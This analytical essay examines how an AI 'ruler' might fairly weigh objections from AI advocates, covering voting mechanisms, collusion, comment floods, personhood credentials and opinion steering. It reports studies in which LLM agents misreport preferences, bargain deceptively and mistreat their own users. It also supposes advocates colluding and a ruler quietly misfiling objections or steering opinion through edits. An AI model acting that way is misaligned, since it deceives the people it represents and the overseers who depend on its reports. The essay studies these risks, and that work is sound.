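A ruler that learned from feedback instead of counting votes would face the same problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. The paper proves that under one existing method, a single person who misreports their preferences can, in the worst case, ruin the result almost completely. In its example, that person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by overstating a preference about something that nobody,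 including them, cares about. But a strategyproof method can be just as bad. With k people, it can guarantee a result at most 1/k as good as the best possible one, because an extension of the same theorem shows that it must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system estimates how much each person cares about each feature of an outcome and takes the median for every feature. Lying gains a person very little if everyone compares enough examples. However, the proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which it can't do when, for example, a deeper reservoir floods more houses. Their limit on the remaining loss also rises with the number of people unless each person makes far more comparisons, so it is too high to be useful for 8 billion people.

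The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A ruler can get around it by making people give up something for influence, whether money, credits or chances to object to something else.

### Paying for changing the outcome

In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, Clarke (1971) proposed a tax under which each person does best by reporting honestly. Everyone reports how much money a project is worth to them, using a negative number if they would lose by it, and the ruler approves the project if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the others.

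Suppose three parties value a project at +60, −25 and −20, in thousands of dollars. The total is +15, so it goes ahead.

| Party | Value | Total without this party | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +60 | −45 | 45 |
| Second | −25 | +40 | 0 |
| Third | −20 | +35 | 0 |

Without the first party, the project would have failed, so she pays 45. If the project were worth only 40 to her, she could still get it approved by claiming 60, but she would pay 45 for something worth 40. If only the second party exaggerated, claiming −100, he would stop the project and pay 40 to avoid a loss of 25.

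Now suppose both opponents claim −100. The total is −140, so the project fails. Removing either opponent's claim would still leave the total at −40, so neither changed the outcome alone and neither pays anything. They hardly need to trust each other, because once one claims −100, the other gains nothing by telling the truth.

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, championed the tax but admitted that suitably designed coalitions could exploit it. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, call this approach extremely sensitive to collusion by even a very small group. People who want to collude first have to find each other and agree on a story, which advocates could do in seconds for everyone in the valley.

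The tax can cause problems even without collusion. Tideman and Tullock discuss a proposal to tear down one person's house to make a park. If the neighbours value the park more than the owner values the house, the owner loses it without compensation. They suggest a constitutional rule that the owner must receive reasonable compensation. But paying people according to the losses they report would encourage them to exaggerate, so someone else would have to value the valley's houses. A poor farmer also can't offer much money to keep her home, however much she wants to stay.

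The ruler can't return the tax in proportion to people's losses either, because people would then adjust their reports to get more of it. Giving the money to people who didn't take part would keep the reports honest, but if every person on Earth has an advocate, there is nobody to give it to. Dividing the money equally among everyone, however, hardly distorts the reports once there are more than about a hundred voters.

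Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the method in groups of 10 to 60 people. It took some time but wasn't otherwise difficult, and its result differed from a majority vote's in about a tenth of the cases. Many participants appreciated that it took account of how strongly people felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one vote per person. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) criticizes the practicality of this family of rules.

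### Quadratic voting

Lalley and Weyl propose that people buy votes with voice credits instead of money. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across many decisions, which removes the advantage of being rich. In quadratic voting, casting v votes on one decision takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100.

The price rises this way so that people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Someone with v votes pays about 2v credits for one more. She keeps buying until that price equals the value of another vote to her, which is the strength of her preference times the chance that one vote decides the outcome. If everyone estimates the same chance, a person who cares ten times as much buys ten times as many votes. Lalley and Weyl prove that under this assumption only quadratic pricing always leads to the option with the greatest total value. If each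 extra vote cost the same, the people with the most intense preferences would decide everything. If the price rose extremely steeply, everyone would buy one vote, as in an ordinary election.

The rule fails if one person can pose as many people. Someone with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but if she splits the credits among 100 false identities, each can buy one vote for one credit, giving her 100 votes. The payments company Circle points out that such splitting can turn quadratic voting into a system in which every credit buys one vote. Proof that each advocate represents a real person would prevent this.

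But advocates could get the same result without any false identities. Suppose the farmer and 99 other real people each care about a different decision and have 100 credits each. On her own, the farmer can buy 10 votes against the reservoir. If their advocates agree that each person will spend one credit on each of the 100 decisions, she gets 100 votes against the reservoir, and everyone else gets 100 votes on the decision they care about. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) uses approximate calculations to argue that collusion does little damage in plausible cases. That may be right for people, who would struggle to find 99 suitable partners and hold them to their promises, but it is much less reassuring about advocates.

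Even without collusion, quadratic voting would not protect the valley from a large number of small gains, because it is designed to maximise total value. If all 30 million city customers spend one credit each in favour of the reservoir, they cast 30 million votes. To match them, each of the 40,000 valley residents would need to cast 750 votes, which would take 562,500 credits each. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against high-stakes political uses without further experiments on a smaller scale.

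### A limited number of grave objections

The ruler could instead limit how often each advocate may call a plan a grave harm to its person, for example to five of the next hundred plans. If the farmer's advocate wastes one of the five on a new bus timetable, it may have none left for the reservoir.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) introduced the idea with an example in which two people choose between two options. Each person favours one of the options either a little (1) or a lot (2), and all four possibilities are equally likely. If they disagree, the one who cares more should win. But with only one decision, both will claim to care a lot, and the best they can do is toss a coin.

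Suppose they face many such decisions at once. Each person must claim a strong preference for the first option on a quarter of them, a weak preference for it on another quarter, and strong and weak preferences for the second option on a quarter each. Someone who reports a strong preference as weak and a weak one as strong would be more likely to win where she cares little and lose where she cares a lot, so she has no reason to lie. She may still have to misreport occasionally because her real preferences don't divide exactly into quarters. With K decisions, the share of these forced lies is on the order of 1/√K, or roughly 10 per cent for a hundred decisions and 1 per cent for ten thousand. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected one of the bounds in the original paper, but the theorem still holds.

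The proof assumes that each person's preferences on different decisions are independent and follow a known pattern. The valley's residents don't fit this assumption. The farmer who faces the reservoir may also face its access road, its power line and a quarry for its stone. Once she has used up her grave objections, the ruler treats her next loss as minor, however serious it is. A cynical ruler could propose a few terrible plans that it doesn't mean to carry out, wait for the residents to use up their objections, and then announce the reservoir.

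Jackson and Sonnenschein recognise a similar problem in an example about trade. A seller deals in 500 objects and must report each of five possible values for a fifth of them. If she happens to value all 500 highly, the budget forces her to understate the value of 300, and she can expect to lose by taking part. They solve this by letting anyone withdraw, which leaves all 500 as they were. But a farmer who could withdraw on those terms could veto every plan the ruler had linked to the reservoir.

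Their protection against collusion would also harm the valley. If several people's reports match in a way that independent reports rarely would, the rule replaces that group's reports with random ones. It would do the same to the honest reports of 40,000 neighbours who all call the same reservoir a grave harm, because those reports would match just as colluding ones do.

Budgets are more suitable for routine matters, such as timetables and street lighting, where most people can expect to get their way on some decisions and not on others. They should never apply to information, because an engineer who has used up his budget of five grave objections may still be right about a fault.

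### Checking what people claim

A ruler that can check claims doesn't have to rely on incentives alone. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) works out the best rule for a ruler who must accept or reject a plan, can't pay anyone, and can check a person's claim at a cost. Each person can either vote for or against, which gets a default weight, or state how much is at stake for them. The ruler subtracts the cost of checking from each stated amount, adds everything up, and checks a claim only if it changes the decision.

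Suppose that a plan's benefits come to +50 and three residents vote against it, each with a default weight of −10. The total is +20, so the ruler accepts the plan. If one of the residents claims a loss of 45 and a check costs 5, her claim counts as −40 and the total falls to −10. This changes the decision, so the ruler checks her claim. The plan fails if the claim is true and goes ahead if she lied. A claim of 25 would count as −20 and leave the total at +10, so the ruler would not need to check it.

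This saves a lot of checking, but it has the same weakness as the Clarke tax. If two of the residents each claim a loss of 100, the plan would still fail if either one had just voted instead of making a claim, so neither claim changes the decision and the ruler checks neither. The ruler should therefore also check some claims at random.

Random checks work only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an advocate's exaggeration gains G if nobody notices, the ruler checks a share q of all claims, and a liar who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Lying doesn't pay if

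q × F ≥ (1 − q) × G

To deter exaggeration, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain if the ruler checks a tenth of the claims, and at least 99 times if it checks one in a hundred. At the lower rate, the penalty for an exaggeration worth $10,000 would be $990,000, which would ruin a farmer whose advocate had misread her accounts. Checking a tenth is practical in the valley, because it would mean spending an hour with each of 4,000 residents, or about two years' work for one person.

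It also seems wrong to punish the farmer for a false claim that her advocate made without her approval. The ruler could hold the advocate's developer responsible instead, which would make checking much more efficient. If one model represents a billion people, a thousand random checks will show roughly how exaggerated its claims are on average, and the ruler could then bar its developer from submitting claims. The ruler shouldn't scale down all of that model's claims, because that would penalize honest people for other people's false claims.

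A superintelligent ruler could check much more than an agency, which might send inspectors to a few hundred farms. The ruler could compare every farmer's claim with satellite images of her trees, local fruit prices, her tax returns and what she told her insurer. Each check might take almost no effort, in which case people's detailed claims would count at nearly full value in Erlanson and Kleiner's model.

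This ability has limits, because no record shows how much the farmer would mind leaving the house where she grew up, and she could exaggerate that loss without being caught. Checking her honesty could also mean searching her private life, which might frighten her out of objecting. A ruler that checks complaints about its own plan can also dismiss the inconvenient ones as lies. If nobody else can follow its reasoning, an independent body should at least repeat a random sample of the checks by simpler means, such as visiting the farm.

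### How AI agents behave

Experiments with language-model agents suggest that advocates would sometimes lie for their people, though not always skilfully. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents under different rules for assigning people to places. One rule, the Boston mechanism, fills places first with the people who rank them first. An applicant who fails to get a popular first choice may then find that her second choice is already full, so she can sometimes do better by ranking a safe option first. Agents that misreported in this way often got places they preferred. Under another rule, called EADA, misreporting brought much less benefit, but some agents did it anyway. They may have misunderstood the rule or tried to game it and failed, and the experiments don't establish which. Even a rule that makes honesty the best policy may therefore not be enough to make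 advocates honest.

Contact with its user may make an agent less honest. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared the same negotiations with and without an agent's user present. Over 11,200 runs with eight models and seven games, parties with a user present got 13.7 per cent more on average. Their agents bargained more aggressively, and misbehaviour towards the other side roughly doubled. In 14.3 per cent of games, the agents also misbehaved towards their own users. This happened even when the user sent only neutral, prewritten messages, and the misbehaviour did not correlate with the results.

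That is awkward because an advocate needs to talk to its person to represent her accurately. It also means the ruler can't certify an advocate as honest by testing it alone with fixed instructions, or by looking only at what it wins. The tests would have to include people, and someone would have to read what the advocates wrote.

Agents also seem to give too much weight to opening offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. The agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the two sides valued. If the ruler's own agents have this weakness, an inflated first claim will help the advocate who makes it, even when the ruler's agents suspect that it is inflated.

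Finally, agents might coordinate even if their developers meant to keep them separate. They could exchange messages, or copies of the same model could independently come up with the same lie.

### When one neighbour has a better advocate

The budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues showed that an agent's influence depends partly on the model it runs on, so two growers with identical orchards could get different compensation. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found large differences between models when agents negotiated prices as buyers and sellers. Models with more parameters got bigger discounts when buying and higher profits when selling. GPT-3.5 did worst, and the models in that study are now old.

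The ruler's side of the conversation may matter more than the advocate's. In the bargaining experiments, the choice of seller model affected the results much more than the choice of buyer model. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) had every model play both the agent that asks for something and the agent that holds it, in 1,049 games, to separate their effects on how much changed hands. It gives the deciding role to the agent that receives the request. If this is also true of objections, the ruler could do a lot to offset differences between advocates by choosing and training its own aggregator well, without waiting for everybody to get an equally good advocate. A ruler could also make all the advocates ineffective by choosing a stubborn aggregator.

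Giving everyone the same free advocate would remove the inequality more directly. But then one model's blind spots would affect all 8 billion people, and rich people could still pay for advice on what to tell their advocate.

A better approach is to leave less to negotiation. The ruler could publish a standard payment for each orchard tree by age and variety, and pay it to every grower. A grower who claims more would have to accept a check, as in Erlanson and Kleiner's rule, and would get the higher amount if the check confirmed the claim. Growers would then gain very little from an advocate's eloquence, though a good advocate might still notice a loss that the standard payment leaves out. The ruler could reduce that advantage by extending every confirmed correction to all growers in the same position, including those whose advocates missed the loss.

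## Floods of objections and proof that a real person stands behind each

A standard payment for every orchard tree is fair only if the growers are real. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, writing a 150-word objection costs about a hundredth of a cent, so anyone with $100 could produce objections from a million invented growers.

Flooding means sending so many objections that the aggregator misjudges them or can't process them. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many people. The remedy is proof that each objector is a real person. Such proof doesn't help if someone uses real people's names without asking them, so the ruler also has to find out whether they agreed. A flood can also come from real people who did agree, because their advocates can object to everything without effort. Since nobody has cheated, the ruler can only make the advocates more selective or learn to handle more objections.

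The US Federal Communications Commission received all three kinds in 2017, among more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. A 2021 report by the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A college student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal, mostly in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, had earlier reported that nearly half of all the comments came from stolen identities. Meanwhile, according to Common Dreams, the advocacy group Fight for the Future collected more than 1.6 million comments and submitted them all in one day, which could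 have looked like an attack to anyone watching only the hourly totals.

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes comments that arrive in bulk, comments that a computer wrote, and comments falsely attributed to someone. A comment can fall into just one of these categories or all three. For example, a computer can write a comment that its sender fully agrees with, and a forger can type one by hand. Software would write every advocate's objection, so identifying fakes would depend on whether a real person stands behind each objection rather than on who or what wrote it.

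### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted seven to five to reject two rules meant to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The district regulates air quality for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules would have put fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

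Before Southern California's air board voted to reject pollution rules, the air district received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Agency insiders said that an item on the board's agenda typically attracts only a handful of comments. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reported that, according to public records, the emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

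The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested those three might have forgotten after nearly a year. The district said it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

It was right about that. Even if the five were typical of all the senders, three denials out of five are consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the emails being unauthorised. And the five may not have been typical, since people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply.

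The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, took credit for it in a sponsored article that claimed it had left the district's staff "reeling". But consultants have an interest in making their campaigns sound effective, and Klink also pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, gave the cost to households as her reason. Two changed votes would have been enough to reverse the result, but nobody has shown that the emails changed any.

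AI's role in the campaign is disputed. CiviClick sells a tool that helps clients write custom letters, which look more spontaneous than copies of one letter. After the newspaper published its story, Clevinger said AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although other campaigns were using the tool. He would not explain how the company had produced the emails or found the senders, citing confidentiality agreements. He had earlier said the campaign contacted more than half a million people from a database. If so, about one in 25 responded, which doesn't by itself suggest forgery. Klink didn't answer questions about who had paid.

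Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air board, was less cautious in an opinion piece for the Los Angeles Times. She called the emails a "flood of fake comments" and noted that a majority of those who replied had denied sending them, but that majority was three people. The evidence of forgery is stronger for a San Francisco Bay Area campaign she also described, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* had investigated. An industry group had submitted dozens of comments through a similar platform, and ten of the named residents said they had not sent them.

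Even if every email to the district was genuine, the senders were at most about one in 850 of its residents, and they were not a random sample. The board would have learned more about what the public thought of the fees from a poll.

### The floods of 2026

The US Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would let political appointees decide which research the government funds. In July 2026, news outlets reported that the rule had drawn about half a million comments. McKenzie (2026), writing for the American Institute of Physics, gave the total as 496,769.

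That total was wrong because Regulations.gov relied on numbers that commenters entered themselves. When people attached a file to a comment, the form included a box for how many people or organisations the file represented, and the site added whatever number they entered to the published count. In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad describe testing this on a proposal about wilderness land. They submitted one comment and stated that it represented 999,999 entities. By the next day, the count had risen from 310 to more than a million.

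Marcum and Haddad guessed that the true number of comments on the grants rule was close to the 50,000 or so that the site had published by then. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) later reported that the site had published 164,654 by October, so their guess was much too low. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question in September but left the old totals in place. A maintenance order for a single Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four published. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that count, but they can't think of another explanation.

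Inflating the counts required neither AI nor false identities. The ruler could prevent this kind of fraud by publishing only totals backed by objections it can produce.

The opposition to the grants rule was probably genuine. Tech Policy Press analysed the roughly 51,000 comments published by 9 July and found that 94 per cent opposed the rule and only about 16 per cent of all comments were form letters. It concluded that the opposition came overwhelmingly from ordinary people rather than organised campaigns. But a low share of form letters is weaker evidence of this than it used to be, because a campaign can now use a model to write a different letter for each supporter.

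Ohio officials have received comments that appear to be fake, promoting fossil fuels and attacking renewable energy. The Society of Environmental Journalists summarised the situation in August in *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). Campaigners fear more comments in the names of people who didn't agree to them or don't exist, and regulators have done little about the problem. The summary gives no figures, so the scale is hard to judge.

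Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, are the closest existing parallel to a flood of objections from AI advocates. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, of which 88 per cent were about credit reports. The CFPB blames firms that charge people to repair their credit records, social media influencers, businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores, and AI tools that may act as a person's agent. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

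Companies returned about 470,000 of the 2025 complaints because they suspected fraud and another 63,000 because someone without authority had submitted them, together about 9 per cent of the complaints the CFPB sent to companies. But the companies were judging complaints about themselves, and a single credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90 per cent of the returns for suspected fraud. Companies also reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 37 per cent of cases. They did not all define such relief in the same way, but the figure suggests that many of the complaints were valid.

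*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand for government services across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. Some German social courts, for example, blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of the surges. In almost all of them, people used a language model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. Software that also finds the right form and submits it could make the surges much larger.

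Floods of comments were also growing before ChatGPT made language models widely available in late 2022. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that Regulations.gov published an average of 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025.

### What a letter used to show

Officials could once learn something from a letter before they opened it. Its author had spent an evening on it, so she presumably cared.

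Suppose people's concern about the reservoir is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, and writing a letter takes effort equal to 80 on the same scale. Only people whose concern exceeds 80 will write, and their average concern is 90. If advocates reduce the effort to 1, nearly everybody writes and the average falls to about 50. The farmer's letter may be better than the one she would have written herself, but sending it no longer distinguishes her from someone who is mildly annoyed.

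Economists have measured a loss of this kind in job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that before language models, the more time applicants spent on an application, the better suited to the job it looked. This was also true among applications by the same person, so the pattern wasn't only due to diligent people writing better.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became more closely tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52 per cent. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs, which a cover letter can't change.

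Something similar may be happening in court. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal civil cases. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that appeared to be AI-written cited legal authorities about 51 per cent more densely than complaints from before AI. Complaints on standard forms showed no such increase. A judge can no longer assume that a complaint full of citations took a long time to prepare, though the study doesn't establish whether the citations were any good. The result for standard forms also suggests that an aggregator could limit empty displays of effort by asking every advocate the same specific questions.

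There seems to be no comparable measurement for public comments. The 52 per cent comes from employers looking for good workers, not for people with a lot to lose, so the loss for a ruler could be larger or smaller.

Effort was also an unfair signal of how much people cared. A retired lawyer who mildly dislikes the dam can write ten pages in an evening, while the farmer may be picking fruit until dark. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study in Boston, where an app for requesting city services increased reports by 33 per cent by making them easier to submit. Presumably many of the problems existed before the app, but the effort of reporting them had kept people quiet. Officials should weigh that against the loss of effort as a signal.

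The ruler could do what the employers did and rely on evidence an advocate can't write. Land records, for example, show that the farmer owns an orchard in the valley, however little effort went into her objection.

### Merging copies and asking the senders

The simplest defence is to merge duplicates, as US agencies already do. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *GSA's Mass and Fake Comments Meeting* describes over 100,000 nearly identical comments from a campaign by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The agency published one record with the number of comments and one example. If an objection provides information, such as a warning about a fault, merging makes it pointless to send copies. But AI advocates would word each objection differently, so merging theirs would require clustering, which carries the risks already described.

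Merging similar objections excludes nobody as long as the aggregator keeps every original, but it may hide a sentence that one person added to a form letter. It also lets whoever does the merging choose the example that represents the group, and makes the total hard for outsiders to check. A US rule on water pollution drew 121,798 comments, of which only 2,095 were published. Marcum and Haddad think that 47 records of mass campaigns probably account for much of the gap.

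To catch stolen names, the ruler can contact a random sample of senders. If a share f of the objections carry names used without consent, the chance that n people who reply will all confirm their objections is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of objections are unauthorised, the chance that 300 replies reveal none of them is about 5 per cent, so the ruler would very probably discover the problem. About 1,000 replies would establish the share of unauthorised objections to within three percentage points. The sample doesn't have to be larger for 8 billion objections than for 20,000, but most of the people in it have to answer, so the ruler should ask within days and keep trying to reach those who haven't replied.

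The district asked its named senders whether they had sent the message. That question wouldn't work with advocates, because many people whose advocates represent them well would truthfully answer that they had never seen the objection. The ruler should instead ask whether they authorised this advocate to speak for them and whether they agree with what it wrote. It should ask the person directly, because a forged advocate would answer yes to both.

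The ruler should use the results to correct totals, not to discard every objection whose sender doesn't reply. Discarding them would exclude people who don't answer calls from strangers and people who are afraid of the ruler. An independent body should make the calls, because a call from the government about one's complaint can be frightening even if it is only a check.

### Limits and deposits

A limit on the number of objections per person would restrain an advocate that objects to everything. It wouldn't stop Sybil attacks, because someone with a million false identities would get a million allowances. Like a budget of grave objections, it would also hurt people such as the farmer, who have the most to object to. An advocate with one objection left could still make it 200 pages long, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that rate limits do little when requests become more complex instead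 of more numerous.

Reading every honest objection wouldn't be expensive enough to justify limiting their number. If 8 billion advocates each objected to 80 plans a week, the number of bills a conscientious American citizen would face, reading everything would cost about $13 million a week at Luna's price. Expert time is the scarce resource, so the ruler could accept any number of objections but limit how often one advocate may demand a second review after an expert rejects its objection. Whoever decides what counts as a second review could still use the rule to get rid of a persistent critic.

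Fees deter every kind of flood and are quick to introduce. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a surge in AI-generated requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work in most cases but warn that they often make access to public services less equal.

A small refundable deposit would be gentler. Suppose each objection requires $10, which the sender gets back after a month unless the objection turns out to be fake. An honest sender would lose about four cents in interest, at 5 per cent a year. Someone who sends a million fakes would have to put up $10 million, and would lose all of it if the ruler detected every fake. There seems to be no published trial of such deposits for public comments.

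Even so, hundreds of millions of people live on less than $3 a day and could not spare $10 for a month. The deposit would also fail to deter a construction company that expects to earn billions from the dam. If the ruler waived it for poor people, someone sending a flood of objections would attribute them to invented poor people. The bigger danger is that a ruler with the power to decide which objections forfeit the deposit could fine its critics. A sender should therefore lose the deposit only for using a false or stolen identity, never for being wrong, and a court or another independent body should decide.

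### Proving that someone is one person

Websites have long used puzzles to keep out software. In 2021, GSA announced that Regulations.gov would use one such test, reCAPTCHA, so that only "real people" could enter. This can't work for AI advocates, because reCAPTCHA checks whether a person is at the keyboard, and people use advocates so that they don't have to be there.

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which doesn't reveal which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, made the best-known proposal. There are several technical designs, but a typical one could work like this for the reservoir:

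1. The farmer visits an issuer, which checks that she is a real person and has no credential yet.
2. Her phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a matching public code to its list of valid credentials.
3. When her advocate objects, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. It shows that she holds the secret behind one of the codes on the list, but not which one.
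4. The phone also calculates a tag from her secret and the name of the decision, and attaches it to the objection.

The tag prevents her from posing as several people. It can be written as

tag = H(secret, decision)

where H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. If she objects to the reservoir twice, both objections carry the same tag and the aggregator knows that they come from one person. If she also objects to a road, the tag is different, so nobody can use the tags to link her objections to different plans. The proof in step 3 also covers the tag, so she can't simply make one up.

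This would stop a Sybil attack, including the splitting of votes over false identities that undermines quadratic voting. It would also make stolen names much less useful, since a name and address would no longer be enough. But it would not show that the farmer agrees with her advocate, or stop her from renting out her credential. At $5 each, a million rented credentials would cost $5 million, far less than the $15 billion the dam might save its customers. Credentials also would not stop real people's advocates from objecting to everything, although they would make limits per person enforceable.

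The check in step 1 is the hardest part. One design in *Personhood Credentials* (2025) recognises people by their iris patterns. The issuer has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled, so enrolling 8 billion people would take about 32 billion billion comparisons. Even if the software confused only one pair of strangers in a trillion, it would make about 32 million false matches, and each could leave someone without a credential. Checking official documents instead would exclude people who have none. People without a phone, and those who distrust the issuer too much to be scanned, would also have no say in the decisions.

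The issuer could refuse credentials to a people who oppose the ruler, or cancel them just before a decision. It could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy that protects the farmer would make it hard to tell their objections from hers. Auditors could compare the number of credentials issued in each district with the census. They would notice if the valley had 60,000 credentials for 40,000 residents, but they might miss a few extra in every town.

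The ruler should not issue the credentials. Having several independent issuers would let someone refused by one apply to another, but with five issuers, one person might obtain five credentials. That may be acceptable, since someone with only five identities can't do much harm by flooding the system.

### When the flood is honest

Strict filters can shut out real campaigns. In August 2025, GSA switched off the tool that let organisations collect comments on their own websites and submit them to Regulations.gov, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Individuals could still comment on the site, but Katie Tracy of the campaign group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that they would have to navigate an "arduous and complicated system". In 2017, Fight for the Future had sent the government 1.6 million comments through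 a similar channel.

A reader who commented on Marcum and Haddad's July post also argued for keeping bulk submissions. He said he had examined every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and that only groups that were not legitimate organisations had inflated their numbers. An organisation that wants to persuade an agency risks its reputation if it lies. He would let registered organisations submit comments in bulk, because otherwise they will send a million supporters to the website one by one. This seems sensible for established groups, but it would exclude the valley's residents if they had only started to organise last week.

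The CFPB now makes people verify an email address and a mobile phone when they create an account, and warns them to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before complaining. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects that the new notices make it harder for people to get help. Both sides may be right, since a step that hinders a credit repair firm's software can also discourage an elderly man with a real error in his record.

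The proof an objector must give should therefore depend on what the objection asks for. A count of how many people oppose the dam needs proof that each is a different person. The farmer's claim for compensation needs proof that she owns the orchard, which no personhood credential provides. A report of a fault needs neither, because the fault is equally dangerous whoever reports it. US law already allows anonymous comments. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that the statute behind notice and comment doesn't require people to identify themselves.

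But if the ruler accepts anonymous reports, an attacker can instead hide a true report among fakes. On the earlier figures, drilling for a fault costs $1 million and is worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 1 in 10,000. Suppose one true report arrives with 1,000 fakes that look just as credible, each about a different place under the dam. Each report then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so the ruler should still drill at every reported place, at a cost of about $1 billion. With 100,000 fakes, which would cost about $10 to write, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000, so drilling is no longer worthwhile anywhere and the true report goes unchecked.

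The ruler would need cheap ways to tell the reports apart before sending out a drilling team. A model could compare each report with old construction plans and satellite images, and ask its sender for details. An engineer willing to give up anonymity can do more by meeting a geologist at the tunnel and pointing to the cracked rock.

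## What obliges the ruler to answer objections

A geologist who has seen the cracked rock still has to report it to the ruler, and nothing described so far forces the ruler to take notice. If the ruler also runs the aggregator, it can file the report under general complaints about dams and announce that it has considered every objection. The engineer might find out that her warning had disappeared, but she couldn't tell how many others had, because nobody could read 8 billion objections.

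Misreporting is hard to notice too. Suppose the ruler publishes a summary stating that the valley's residents will accept the reservoir if they get more money. The farmer knows this isn't true of her, but she can't tell whether it is true of her neighbours, and each of them may be in the same position.

### Steering by rewording

The ruler wouldn't have to delete anything. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep each writer's voice and meaning. Software placed the original and edited texts on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction on most topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis left out edits that reversed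 a post's stance, since a user would be unlikely to share those.

Small shifts can build up when people respond to each other's edited posts. In the paper's mathematical model, a person's opinion is a weighted average of the one they started with, which has weight λ, and the opinions they see from others, which have weight 1 − λ. In the simplest version, an AI system changes every opinion x before others see it:

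f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the opinion that the system leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls other opinions towards ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the average opinion eventually shifts by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times as much as it would after a single round of edits.

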